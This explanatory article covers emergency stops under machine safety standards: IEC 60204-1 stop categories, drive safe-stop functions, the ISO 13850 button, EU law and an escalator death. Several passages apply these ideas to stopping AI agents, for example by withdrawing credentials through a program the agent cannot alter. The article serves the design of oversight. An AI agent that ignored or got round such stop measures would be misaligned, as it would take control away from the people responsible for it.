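# Emergency Stops in Machine and Robot Safety Standards, and Their Use as a Model for Stopping AI Agents

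## What machine safety standards are and how a stop fits into them

An emergency stop is a stop that a person starts with a single action, usually by hitting a red button, to end or avert a dangerous situation. Presses, saws, conveyors and industrial robots have one. Machine safety standards, which engineers have developed over several decades, specify which parts of the machine it must halt, how rarely it may fail, and what has to happen before the machine runs again. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish most of these standards. People now also have to stop AI agents, which are language models that use tools to take actions such as sending messages or deleting files. Engineers wrote the standards for machines with motors and moving parts, so it is an open question how much of their work applies to software.

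### The vocabulary, on a table saw

On a table saw, an electric motor turns a circular blade and the operator pushes a board into it by hand. The blade is a hazard, which the European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines as a potential source of injury or damage to health. Risk combines the probability of an injury with its severity. A locked cover makes the risk much lower, but the blade is still the same hazard. The motor is the actuator, the part that produces motion. The emergency stop standard ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), gives solenoids and hydraulic cylinders as other examples.

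Suppose the saw has a hinged cover with a switch that cuts the motor when someone opens the cover. The switch and its wiring perform a safety function, meaning a function whose failure can immediately increase the risk. A counter that logs running hours does not perform a safety function. The resulting stop is a protective stop because a safeguard starts it, whereas switching the saw off at the end of the shift is a normal stop.

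The saw is in its safe state when it no longer threatens harm, with the blade at rest and the motor unable to start. Cutting the power does not make it safe at once, because a heavy blade keeps turning for some seconds. The European Union therefore requires an automatic brake on many woodworking machines where someone could touch the tool as it runs down. If that brake needs electricity, cutting all the power makes the saw more dangerous while the blade coasts, so ISO notes that braking devices may have to keep operating during an emergency stop. Even a simple machine can be off but still unsafe, which is why IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, has three stop categories that differ in when, and whether, the power goes off.

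### The order of risk reduction

A designer is supposed to assess and reduce a machine's risks before thinking about a stop button. Under ISO 12100, the *Safety of machinery* standard on general design principles, the designer identifies the hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, and then eliminates the hazards or reduces the risks far enough. The reduction follows a fixed order, with safe design first, safeguards second, and warnings and instructions last. European Union law requires the same order, so a manufacturer may not skip a step because a later one is cheaper.

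For the saw, the first step might be to add a mechanical feed that keeps hands away from the blade. If the saw has to remain hand-fed, the second step is to add a blade guard, the switched cover and the brake. The manual then describes any remaining risk and any training or protective equipment the user needs. Guards come before warnings because a guard protects an operator who is tired or distracted, while a warning only helps one who has read it and remembers it.

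The emergency stop belongs with the protective measures of the second step, but ISO classes it as a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers to use it in place of safeguards. The European Union also treats it as a backup. Someone has to notice the danger, decide to act and reach the button, and a saw blade can cut off a finger well before then. Both ISO 13850 and the Regulation exempt machines on which an emergency stop would not help. Under the Regulation, these are machines where it would not shorten the stopping time or would not make possible the special measures that the risk requires.

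This ranking also applies to AI agents. If a company's only protection against a misbehaving agent is switching it off, machine builders would say it has started with the backup. The company would first have to ask whether the agent needs to be able to delete files at all, and then what checks would block a bad request before the agent carries it out.

### Three layers of standards

ISO and the IEC sort machine safety standards into three types. Type-A standards give basic concepts and design principles for machinery in general. Each type-B standard covers one aspect of safety, such as safe distances, or one kind of safeguard, such as two-hand controls, across many machines. Type-C standards give detailed requirements for a particular machine or group of machines. If a type-C standard differs from a type-A or type-B standard, the type-C standard takes precedence. A robot manufacturer therefore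 works from the general emergency stop standard but follows the robot standard wherever the two differ.

*International standardization*, by the sensor manufacturer Leuze, lists the standards of each type. Most share the main title *Safety of machinery*, so engineers refer to them by number.

| Standard | Type | Subject | Current edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | A | Risk assessment and risk reduction | 2010 |
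| IEC 60204-1 | B | Electrical equipment of machines, including stop categories | 2016, with an amendment of 2021 |
| ISO 13850 | B | The emergency stop function | 2015 |
| ISO 13849-1 | B | Reliability of the control parts that perform safety functions | 2023 |
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | C | Industrial robots | 2025 |

Three of the five standards are due for change or under review. ISO 12100 is furthest along. Certifico, an Italian publisher on product compliance, reports that voting on a third draft of the new edition closed on 15 September 2026. According to DIN, the German standards institute, the revision adds material on hygiene, cybersecurity and "protection against corruption", meaning protection against accidental or deliberate changes to software and data.

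The current text of IEC 60204-1 is edition 6.1, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), and the set of related standards that the IEC (2026) put on sale in July still includes it. The IEC is preparing a seventh edition, forecast for April 2028. Europe uses a slightly modified version, EN 60204-1:2018, which received its own amendment in 2025. ISO 13850 entered periodic review in October 2025, and ISO still lists the 2015 text as current.

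### How a voluntary standard acquires legal force

Leuze describes standards as agreements among manufacturers, operating companies, inspection bodies and others, with no immediate legal effect. The European Union gives them an indirect legal effect through its machinery law, which sets "essential health and safety requirements" in general terms and leaves most of the technical detail to standards. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to draft standards that cover those requirements, and publishes references to the finished ones in the Official Journal. If a machine conforms to one of these harmonised standards, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

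The standard is voluntary, so a manufacturer can still demonstrate safety in some other way, but for some machines this is expensive. The Regulation lists hand-fed circular saws among its higher-risk products, and the maker of such a saw may certify it without outside help only by applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this purpose, has to assess the saw or the maker's quality system.

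The EU Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, which member states had to carry over into national law, applies until 20 January 2027. On that day Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces it and applies directly in every member state. (Some accounts give 14 January, the date in the original text; IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, explains the correction.) Products that a manufacturer placed on the market under the Directive before that date may remain on sale.

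It is less clear which standards will give a presumption of conformity on the day the Regulation starts to apply. *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), an April record of the Commission's machinery expert group, says the first decision citing standards under the Regulation is still to come and is a priority. Certifico points out that the 2010 edition of ISO 12100 is not harmonised under the Regulation and does not cover all of its requirements, so the Regulation could start to apply without a harmonised type-A standard. The order of risk reduction would still be mandatory, because the Regulation itself sets it out.

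The European Union requires every machine to have at least one emergency stop device, except portable hand-held or hand-guided machines and those where a stop would not help. People must be able to identify, see and reach the device quickly. It must stop the hazardous process as fast as possible without creating additional risks and, where necessary, trigger protective movements, such as opening rollers to free a trapped hand. The stop command must stay in force until someone deliberately releases the device, and releasing it must allow a restart without causing one. The function must be available in every operating mode. Where machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to halt connected equipment if it would be dangerous to keep it running. ISO 13850 turns these requirements into detailed rules for the button.

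None of this binds the operator of an AI agent on an office computer. The Regulation's main definition of machinery requires linked parts, at least one of which moves, and ordinary information technology equipment is outside its scope. The Regulation does cover software that performs a safety function on a machine. If that software uses machine learning and its behaviour can keep evolving, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, whatever standards it applied. The Regulation also requires the control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times.

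Rules specific to AI in machines are still pending. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, a critical commentary, reports that legislators removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act in 2026 and gave the Commission until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation instead.

### The parts of an AI agent

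An AI agent has separable parts, including a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and a host program, which is conventional software that runs the model and carries out its requests. Suppose a user wants a shared folder tidied. The host program gives the model the instruction and a description of the available tools, which can list, move and delete files. The model's output contains a request in a fixed format, perhaps to delete a particular file. The host program carries out the request through the storage service and adds the result to the text the model receives next. This cycle repeats until the output contains no further request or the host program stops it. The storage service accepts the deletion because the host program presents credentials, which are passwords or keys it holds for the user. The tools are the closest thing an agent has to a machine's actuators. The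 credentials are a little like its power supply, because withdrawing them can leave the model running but unable to access the files.

The harm differs too, because ISO 12100 covers injury to people but not damage to property, while an agent on an office computer mostly damages data. ISO 13850 is closer to the agent's case, since its definition of an emergency stop includes averting damage "to work in progress".

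### Four questions for any stop

The saw and the agent have little in common physically, but the same four questions apply to both.

1. What stops? On the saw it is the blade, and perhaps a powered feed as well. On an agent it could be the model, the host program, or a single tool while the rest carries on.
2. Who may stop it? Anyone within reach can press the button on a saw. An agent may run on a computer that the people it affects have no access to.
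3. How surely does the stop work? A switch can weld shut and a brake can wear out. A stop command to an agent may arrive as just another piece of text for the model to process.
4. How does operation resume? Somebody has to decide that the danger is over, release the stop, and then start the machine as a separate act. For an agent, somebody also has to find out what it had already done and which of its tasks it left half finished.

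## Three ways to stop a machine: the categories of IEC 60204-1

An electric motor can slow a machine down as well as drive it. Cutting the power takes that brake away, so a machine that loses power at once may take longer to stop than one that keeps it for another half second. For this reason the three stop categories of IEC 60204-1 differ in what happens to the power:

- In a category 0 stop, the power to the actuators goes off immediately. The IEC calls this an uncontrolled stop.
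- In a category 1 stop, the actuators have power until the machine is at rest, and then the power goes off.
- In a category 2 stop, the actuators also have power until the machine is at rest, but the power stays on afterwards, so the machine can hold its position.

Categories 1 and 2 are controlled stops. "Uncontrolled" only means that the motor no longer controls the movement, and the machine may still have a mechanical brake. The blog article *Stop Categories* quotes a note saying this from an older edition of the standard. The US National Fire Protection Association's standard NFPA 79 also defines stops by category, according to *How machines stop in emergency situations*, an article in the trade magazine Control Design.

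### Braking, coasting and falling

An axis is one direction of powered movement on a machine, such as the movement of a motor-driven carriage along a rail. As an invented example, suppose a carriage is moving along a horizontal rail at 2 m/s. Friction alone slows it at 0.5 m/s², and the motor can brake it at 5 m/s². A body that starts at speed v and slows at a constant rate a stops after a time t = v/a and a distance d = v²/2a.

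In a category 0 stop without a mechanical brake, the carriage coasts for 2/0.5 = 4 seconds and travels 2²/(2 × 0.5) = 4 metres. In a category 1 or category 2 stop, it takes 2/5 = 0.4 seconds and travels 2²/(2 × 5) = 0.4 metres. These two categories differ only after the carriage has stopped, when category 1 cuts power to the motor and category 2 keeps it on.

The longer stop matters most if someone is approaching. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 6.4 metres in 4 seconds but only 0.64 metres in 0.4 seconds. If a light curtain (a row of light beams that triggers a stop when interrupted) protects the carriage, the designer has to mount it further away to allow for the difference. Synapticon's *Safe stop functions* lists this extra distance among the drawbacks of cutting the motor's torque at once. It adds that sudden loss of torque at high speed can damage the workpiece or break a tool, and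 that the axis loses its position reference. Synapticon has an interest in the comparison because it sells drives that perform controlled stops, but its point about distance follows from the figures above. Schneider Electric, another manufacturer, warns users of one of its drives to stay out of the zone of operation while the axis coasts.

A vertical axis has a different problem, because its load can fall before the brake engages. Suppose the motor is holding a load still, and a spring-applied brake closes when the power goes off. (Electricity holds this kind of brake open, so it also closes in a power failure.) If the brake takes 0.1 seconds to engage, nothing holds the load during that time. Ignoring friction, the load falls ½ × 9.81 × 0.1² metres, or about 5 centimetres.

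By then the load is moving at almost 1 m/s, and if the brake slows it at 10 m/s², it falls roughly another 5 centimetres before stopping. If the brake takes twice as long to engage, 0.2 seconds, the initial fall quadruples to about 20 centimetres, which is easily enough to crush a hand.

A category 1 stop lets the designer avoid the drop. The motor holds the load while the brake closes, and the power goes off only after the brake has taken the weight.

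### Why an emergency stop is category 0 or 1

For routine stops, IEC 60204-1 lets the designer use any of the three categories, depending on the risk assessment and what the machine has to do. A milling machine might use category 2 between cuts to hold its exact position. An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, and the risk assessment determines which.

The likely reason is that a motor that still has power can move again. After a category 2 stop, a faulty sensor signal or a software error could start the carriage while somebody is leaning over the rail to free a colleague. Once the power is off, no controller error can make the motor turn, and the only remaining danger to the rescuer is movement caused by gravity, springs or other stored energy.

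The rule has an exception that short summaries often omit. If removing the power would create additional risks even after the machine has stopped, the IEC allows an emergency stop that leaves the power on, provided that something monitors the standstill. If the machine moves when it should be still, the power has to go off without creating a hazardous situation. *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a guide from the British supplier Motor Control Warehouse, describes category 2 as "not usually considered suitable" for emergency stops, which leaves room for such cases.

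### Emergency switching off

An emergency stop protects people from dangerous movement, but it can leave dangerous voltages inside the machine. To "remove power" in a category 0 stop, the designer only has to remove the power that produces torque or force. The IEC's examples include disconnecting the supply, opening a clutch and blocking the power electronically. The motor can therefore be unable to turn while the cabinet that feeds it still has mains voltage inside, so the stop may not help someone who is touching a live conductor.

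Emergency switching off is a separate function that protects against electric shock and other electrical dangers. Like an emergency stop, it is started by a single human action, but it cuts the electrical supply to all or part of the installation. The IEC recommends it where only distance or an obstacle keeps people away from live parts, such as some bare conductor bars that supply moving equipment, and where electricity could cause other hazards or damage. Electromechanical switches must disconnect the supply by physically separating their contacts, so the electronic blocking acceptable for a category 0 stop is not enough.

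Emergency switching off also cuts power to motors on the same supply, so it always gives them a category 0 stop. That could be dangerous for a vertical axis with a slow brake. If a machine cannot tolerate such a stop, the IEC suggests that the designer protect people in another way, such as by insulating or enclosing the live parts, so that the machine does not need emergency switching off.

### How a drive carries out the three stops

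Many modern motors get their power from a drive, an electronic unit that sets the motor's speed and torque. IEC 61800-5-2 is the product standard for safety functions inside adjustable-speed drives. *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2*, from the safety equipment maker Pilz, matches three of the standard's safety functions to the three stop categories.

| Stop category | Drive function | While the axis slows down | Once it is at rest |
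|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe torque off (STO) | The motor produces no torque | The motor produces no torque |
| 1 | Safe stop 1 (SS1) | The motor brakes | Safe torque off takes effect |
| 2 | Safe stop 2 (SS2) | The motor brakes | The motor holds its position, and safe operating stop (SOS) monitors it |

Safe torque off is the basis of the other two. It prevents force-producing power from reaching the motor, according to the definition that Schneider Electric reproduces. A drive powers a motor by switching transistors on and off in a precise pattern, and it can block that pattern without disconnecting from the mains. Safe torque off does not apply a brake, so the horizontal carriage would still coast for 4 metres.

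Safe stop 1 adds a braking phase. Schneider Electric's *SS1* describes a drive that brakes on its own when it receives the command, then activates safe torque off, which also blocks a restart. The drive uses safe stop 1 as the fallback for several other safety functions, including those that limit the motor's speed or direction of rotation. If the motor exceeds its speed limit, for example, the drive stops it.

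Safe stop 2 ends with the motor still under power. *SS2-r*, from the drive manufacturer SEW-Eurodrive, describes one version, in which the drive brings the motor to a standstill and then monitors its position through safe operating stop. If the axis moves, the drive activates safe torque off, and a mechanical brake has to hold the axis still. This is close to what the IEC requires for a powered emergency stop under the exception. Robots that work beside people also use a monitored standstill to pause without switching off.

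When one axis of a machine exceeds a limit, more than one drive may need to react. Suppose two motors carry the two ends of a heavy beam, and one of them exceeds its speed limit. If only that motor stops, the beam twists. Pilz describes systems in which the axis only signals the violation, and a higher-level safety controller coordinates the braking of all the axes.

These functions run in electronics that may be on a network, so an attacker might be able to interfere with them. IEC 61800-5-2 has so far excluded cyber security from its requirements. A draft amendment, which the Slovenian standards institute SIST circulated as *Adjustable speed electrical power drive systems* (2026), would delete that exclusion and refer to a technical specification on the security of safety-related control systems. Voting on the draft closed on 22 May 2026.

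### A time limit or a monitored deceleration

SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety sub-functions according to EN 61800-5-2* lists a form of safe stop 1 with time control, SS1-t, and one that monitors the deceleration, SS1-r. The two behave the same way if the braking works.

The time-limited form starts a timer when the stop command arrives and activates safe torque off when the timer runs out, regardless of the motor's speed. The carriage needs 0.4 seconds to brake, so a designer might set the timer to 0.5 seconds. Nothing checks whether the carriage is slowing down. For category 1 stops on one of its drives, Schneider Electric states that the controlled braking is neither safety-relevant nor monitored. Only the removal of torque at the end then counts as the safety function.

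In the monitored form, the drive compares the motor's actual deceleration with a permitted curve. According to SEW-Eurodrive's *SS1-r*, safe torque off takes effect when the motor reaches standstill or as soon as its deceleration goes outside the permitted curve. Schneider Electric also lists SS1-d, in which the safety function controls the deceleration and keeps it within selected limits.

Monitoring requires extra parts to measure speed reliably, and the designer has to set the curve carefully. If the limit is too tight, a carriage with an unusually heavy load will exceed it by braking a little slowly. The drive then removes the torque, and the carriage coasts when a little more braking would have stopped it. A timer that is too short causes a similar problem. From 3 m/s, the carriage needs 0.6 seconds to stop, so a 0.5-second timer would cut the power while the carriage was still moving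 at 0.5 m/s, and the carriage would coast for another 25 centimetres.

Some motors brake by reversing their current, and if the reversal lasts too long, the motor starts to run backwards. Where that could be dangerous or cause damage, the IEC does not let designers rely on a timer alone to prevent it.

### When the braking fails

Now suppose someone presses the emergency stop, but a fault in the drive keeps the carriage moving at 2 m/s. With the time-limited form, the power goes off after 0.5 seconds. By then the carriage has travelled 1 metre, and it coasts for another 4 metres, stopping after 5 metres and 4.5 seconds in total. A simple category 0 stop would have taken 4 metres.

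If the designer had chosen the monitored form, and the monitoring had detected the fault after 0.05 seconds, the carriage would have travelled 0.1 metres before the power was cut and then coasted 4 metres, or 4.1 metres in all. A mechanical brake makes a much larger difference. If the brake takes 0.1 seconds to engage after the power goes off and then slows the carriage at 4 m/s², the carriage travels about 0.7 metres after the power cut instead of 4 metres.

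| Stop from 2 m/s | Without a mechanical brake | With a mechanical brake |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | 4 m | 0.7 m |
| Category 1, braking works | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
| Category 1 with monitored deceleration, braking fails | 4.1 m | 0.8 m |
| Category 1 with a time limit, braking fails | 5 m | 1.7 m |

Suppose a worse fault makes the drive accelerate the carriage at 5 m/s² when it should be braking. After half a second the carriage has travelled 1.6 metres and reached 4.5 m/s. It would then coast for another 20 metres, or until it hit the end of its rail. The timer limits how long the faulty drive can act, but not how much speed the carriage gains in that time. Monitoring that cut the power after 0.05 seconds would keep the total distance to about 5.2 metres.

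### The trade-off

Category 0 depends on the fewest parts. The stop command has to reach whatever removes the power, and after that the drive's software, its speed measurement and the mains supply no longer matter. Any mechanical brake the machine relies on also has to work. Category 1 also needs the drive to brake properly, which it nearly always does, and the machine then usually stops much sooner than in Category 0. The designer relies on the control system for only half a second, because power is removed at the end whether or not the braking worked.

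The designer can use the shorter distance only after showing that the braking fails rarely enough, based on the performance levels in ISO 13849-1. Suppose the carriage has no mechanical brake and the designer cannot rule out the fault that holds it at 2 m/s. People then have to stay at least 5 metres away with a time-limited category 1 stop, compared with 4 metres for category 0. The carriage normally stops in 0.4 metres, but the guard has to be far enough away to protect people if the fault occurs.

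A similar compromise is possible for an AI agent. Suppose an agent is moving a folder by copying each file and then deleting the original. Killing the host program and withdrawing its credentials at once would correspond to category 0 and could leave a half-copied file. In the equivalent of category 1, the host program would finish the current file, while a separate program that the agent could not alter would withdraw the credentials after ten seconds, whether or not the host program had finished. A faulty host program that kept deleting 20 files a second could then delete at most 200 more files before losing access.

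The comparison weakens after that point. Friction slows the carriage, so an engineer can calculate how far it will coast. If the storage service has already accepted a large job from the agent, the job may continue after the credentials are gone, and it will not slow down by itself. Somebody would have to cancel it there.

### How a designer chooses

An emergency stop has to halt the dangerous movement "in an appropriate manner". According to ISO, this can include choosing the best deceleration rate, selecting the stop category and following a predetermined shutdown sequence. On a laser cutting machine, for example, the beam may have to switch off before the axis slows down, because a slower-moving beam burns deeper. The IEC also notes that a stop may have to end functions other than motion.

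A sensible first step in choosing a stop category is to consider what the machine does when it loses power unexpectedly. A power cut or someone turning off the main switch can force a category 0 stop on any machine, so a machine with a category 1 stop still needs to tolerate a sudden loss of power. If the machine stops almost immediately without power, as a slow, high-friction conveyor does, category 0 is the obvious choice for the emergency stop, because a controlled stop would add parts and save hardly any distance.

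If the machine coasts or drops, the designer can add a mechanical brake, use category 1, or do both. With both, the horizontal carriage stops in 0.4 metres when the drive works and 0.8 metres when the monitored braking fails. A designer who can keep people well away from the rail may decide that the cheaper time-limited form is good enough. On the vertical axis, the motor should hold the load until the brake has closed, and the brake must also close quickly enough to stop the load in a power cut. The designer needs the exception for a powered, monitored standstill only if removing power after the machine has stopped would be dangerous, as it would be for a robot that falls over without power.

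## The emergency stop button under ISO 13850: who may stop a machine and how it restarts

The stop categories specify what happens to the power once a stop begins, while ISO 13850 covers who can start an emergency stop, how much of the machine it halts, and what has to happen before work resumes. The 1996 edition included a diagram of the sequence. Someone becomes aware that a stop is necessary, starts it and later resets it, and only then can the machinery restart. Most of the requirements in clause 4.1 of the current edition each protect one of these steps.

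Suppose a conveyor on a packaging line carries boxes to a wrapping machine and then to a palletiser, which stacks them on a pallet. A worker's sleeve catches between the belt and a roller, and a colleague nearby sees it.

### From the press to the standstill

The colleague must be able to stop the line with a single action, without a menu, password or request for confirmation. If the belt runs at 0.5 m/s, an extra step that takes one second lets the roller pull the sleeve and arm in another half metre. Besides buttons, the 1996 edition lists ropes, bars, handles and, for some uses, foot pedals. Anyone beside the conveyor can reach a rope that runs along it, and the line normally has to stop if the rope breaks or comes loose, because a slack rope would still look usable.

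Like European law, ISO 13850 requires the emergency stop to be available whatever the machine is doing. Much dangerous work happens outside automatic operation, such as when someone has opened a guard to clear a jam. If the stop worked only in automatic mode, that person would have neither the guard nor the stop to protect them.

The emergency stop must also override every other function in every operating mode. If the wrapping machine is halfway through a cycle, or another worker presses the start button at the same moment, the stop still takes effect. ISO's one limit on this priority is that the stop must not impair other protective functions, such as the release of trapped people or fire suppression. Cutting the electricity to the whole building would stop the conveyor, but it might also disable the powered mechanism that opens the rollers to free the worker's arm. ANSI's *ISO 13850*,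 a summary by the American standards institute, lists trapping and burns among the hazards that remain when a machine is off.

Because a stop may not create new hazards, parts other than brakes may also need to keep their power. A magnetic chuck, for instance, holds a workpiece in place while a machine grinds or cuts it. If the emergency stop switched off the magnet, the workpiece could fly out while the chuck was still turning, so ISO notes that the magnet may have to stay on. The stop must also finish without any further human action. On the packaging line, the colleague can press the button and go straight to the trapped worker without having to find a brake lever.

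### What one button stops

By default, each emergency stop button stops the whole machine. *ISO13850*, a guide from the industrial switch manufacturer IDEC, quotes the standard's exception: a designer may limit a button to stopping a predetermined part of the machinery, called its span of control, if stopping all the linked machinery could create additional hazards or unnecessarily affect production.

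On the packaging line, a designer might want separate buttons for the conveyor and the palletiser. The conveyor's button can leave the palletiser running, because the palletiser would harmlessly run out of boxes. The palletiser's button must also stop the conveyor, which would otherwise keep delivering boxes until they piled up and fell on someone. ISO's general rule is that pressing a button may not increase the risk in any span of control.

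If a machine has several spans of control, a person at an emergency stop button must be able to tell which part of the machinery it stops and readily connect that part with the hazard. Otherwise, they might press the nearest button, see one machine stop and assume that the danger is over. Pressing one button must not prevent someone from starting an emergency stop in another span, and the machine's instructions must describe how the spans are arranged.

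The exception for production could weaken the emergency stop, since a factory always has a commercial reason to keep more of its machinery running. But a large span of control can also reduce safety. If one button halts an entire plant for an hour, workers may hesitate to press it when they hear an odd noise from one conveyor.

### Reset and restart

An emergency stop button usually latches, so it stays in after someone presses it. No start command may work on the stopped machinery until someone releases the button. Under the 1996 edition, a button must not be able to latch without sending the stop command, and if part of the device fails, sending the command takes priority over latching. A button that latched without stopping anything would be dangerous because people nearby would see it pressed and believe it had worked.

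The standards call this deliberate release a reset. In the 1996 edition, it had to take place at the device itself, and the machine could not restart until people had reset every device they had pressed. If two colleagues press different buttons on the packaging line because a worker's arm is caught in the conveyor, someone at the far end who resets one button cannot restart the conveyor while the other is still pressed. The reset point for a rope should have a view of the rope's whole length. If that is not practicable, the instructions should tell people to walk along the machine and inspect it before resetting.

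The current edition extends the inspection to emergency stops in general. The clause IDEC quotes requires the instructions to tell users to inspect the machinery and look for the reason for the stop before they release the device. The person who twists the button out may not be able to see into the palletiser, but the machine needs a separate start command before it restarts, which gives people time to shout or press the button again.

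During repairs, a mechanic needs to disconnect the machine's energy supply and lock it off rather than rely on a pressed emergency stop button. ISO notes that the emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up. If a mechanic only pressed the button and climbed into the palletiser, a colleague unaware of this could release the button and start the line. Both of the colleague's actions would be deliberate, and neither would break the rules on reset.

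IDEC observes that ISO 13850 requires a deliberate reset but contains no rule for preventing an unintended one. Factories used to prevent unintended resets with buttons that only a key could release. ISO now discourages these because someone could injure a hand by hitting the button while the key is in it. IDEC, which sells padlockable buttons, suggests instead that each worker in the danger zone put a personal padlock on the pressed button and keep the key. This prevents a colleague from resetting the button without knowing that someone is in the danger zone. However, the padlock does not disconnect the machine's energy, so ISO's warning about start-up still applies.

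### Finding and reaching the button

Each operator control station must have an emergency stop device, unless the risk assessment shows that it is unnecessary there. Devices must also be installed anywhere else the assessment shows they are needed. ISO's examples include entrances, exits and loading zones. The operator "and others who could need to actuate them" must be able to reach the devices directly and use them without danger. A hand-operated device should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor, a range that most adults can reach without stretching or kneeling.

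The button must be red and, as far as practicable, have a yellow background. The 1996 edition said an additional label could sometimes be useful, but the current edition recommends having no text or symbols on the button or the background. IDEC explains that a worker who cannot read the words might hesitate, and it expects people to recognise the colours faster than text. This is plausible for a multilingual factory, but IDEC cites no experiment, and it sells the blank yellow plates that fit the recommendation. Arrows showing how to release the button should be nearly the same colour as the button, so that nobody in a hurry tries to stop the machine by twisting it.

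Easy access makes accidental presses more likely. ISO's preferred remedy is a better location, such as one away from a busy walkway. A designer can also change the device's type, size or shape. A protective shroud, a raised collar around the button, is acceptable only if it is necessary, other measures are not practicable, and it does not make the button harder to press. IDEC reports that the standard did not permit such shrouds before 2015.

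Wireless and plug-in control stations, such as the hand-held units for programming robots, cause a different problem. If the unit has no connection, its red button does nothing, but it looks the same as a working one. There must therefore be at least one permanently available emergency stop on the machine itself. The designer must also prevent confusion in at least one of three ways:

- the button changes colour by lighting up when it is active;
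- a cover hides it when it is inactive;
- the user has a proper place to store the disconnected unit.

A light is probably the safest choice because, unlike storage, it does not depend on people putting the unit away every time.

### Pressing without weighing the consequences

Clause 4.1.1.6 of ISO 13850 requires the designer to make sure that a person deciding whether to press the emergency stop does not have to consider its effects. The designer has weeks to work out whether a load will fall, how hard the machine can brake and what must stay powered, but a colleague beside the conveyor has perhaps a second and may never have operated the line.

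This makes it reasonable to let anyone present stop the machine. People normally need training before they may control dangerous equipment, because an uninformed action could hurt someone. But if the designer has made the stop safe in every operating mode, an uninformed press will at worst lose some production and perhaps damage a few boxes, whereas someone could lose an arm if nobody presses the button.

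How sure a person must be before pressing the button depends on how safely the designer has made the machine stop. Suppose, using invented figures, that a needless stop costs €500 and a stop in a real emergency prevents harm equivalent to €500,000. Pressing is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a real emergency is above 500/500,000, or 0.1 per cent, so a vague suspicion is enough. Now suppose the designer did a poor job, and each stop also brings a risk of injury equivalent to €50,000 on average. The threshold rises to 50,500/500,000, or about 10 per cent. A visitor to the factory can hardly judge whether a strange noise has a one in twenty or a one in five chance of being serious, so the decision would have to go to an expert.

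ISO's clause covers how a stop affects the machine and the people around it, but not how the employer responds afterwards. If a company docks the pay of workers who stop the line without good cause, workers again have to consider the consequences before pressing the button, this time for themselves. The employer therefore has to support the designer's work by accepting honest mistakes.

Not every system can meet the clause. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies allocate the power to stop things, contrasts the escalator, which anyone can stop, with the chemical plant. A running plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so an abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. US federal rules therefore assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries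 to let any employee recommend a shutdown to the qualified operator in charge, and to give that operator the authority to order one.

Passenger alarms on trains only sometimes stop the train directly. On current British carriages, Perez explains, the alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations it only sends a message, and the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. This avoids stranding passengers in a tunnel, but they can mistake the delay for a failure, so somebody has to respond to the alarm quickly and visibly. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

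The same test applies to an AI agent. Perez imagines an agent that controls a kitchen oven and lets it overheat while the only person in the room is a child without an account. A stop command in an app would be useless because the child has no permission to give it. A switch on the oven that cut the heat would come much closer to ISO's approach, since the child could use it without understanding the agent. Such a switch is harder to design for an agent that transfers money, because stopping it mid-transfer might leave one account debited and the other not credited. The designer would have to fix that problem before letting any bystander stop the agent.

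### Escalators at Davis station and elsewhere

Public escalators are a hard test of these ideas because the people near the stop button usually have no training and no connection with the operator. Escalators have their own safety standards, but their stop buttons work on the same principle.

At 4:58 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, fell at the bottom of a descending escalator at Davis station near Boston. The escalator caught his clothing, which tightened around his throat. The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, has a marked red stop button at the top and bottom of each escalator. More than a dozen people passed him, and two tried briefly to help, but nobody pressed the button until an MBTA employee arrived 23 minutes after the fall. McCluskey had no pulse by then and died ten days later.

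Accounts of the call for help differ. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that a passer-by called the emergency number after roughly 18 minutes. Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), drawing on Boston media, reports that nobody had contacted the emergency services by the time the employee arrived. This discrepancy does not affect how long the escalator kept running.

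The riders did not have to understand the escalator or ask permission to stop it, but they still did not press the button, perhaps because many did not recognise an emergency. McCluskey had struggled with addiction, according to his family, and a local resident told Cambridge Day that she saw "deep confusion" among the passers-by about how to respond. A man lying on a station floor at five in the morning may look drunk or asleep. But this does not explain why some people, who evidently saw that he needed help, pulled at him instead of stopping the escalator.

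General indifference is not a very convincing explanation either. Perez cites a study by Richard Philpot and colleagues of video footage from several countries, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The study does not show what people usually do at escalators, because a street fight is easier to recognise than an entanglement, but it makes the Davis footage look unusual.

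The MBTA began broadcasting announcements about the stop buttons after the case became public. On 31 July the same escalator caught the clothing of a woman who had fallen. WHDH (2026), a Boston television station, reports that the person ahead of her pressed the button. Perez, citing the *Boston Globe*, puts the time at about two minutes. The woman escaped with a hand injury. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes a similar case in June, in which passers-by stopped an escalator and rescuers freed the trapped person without injury.

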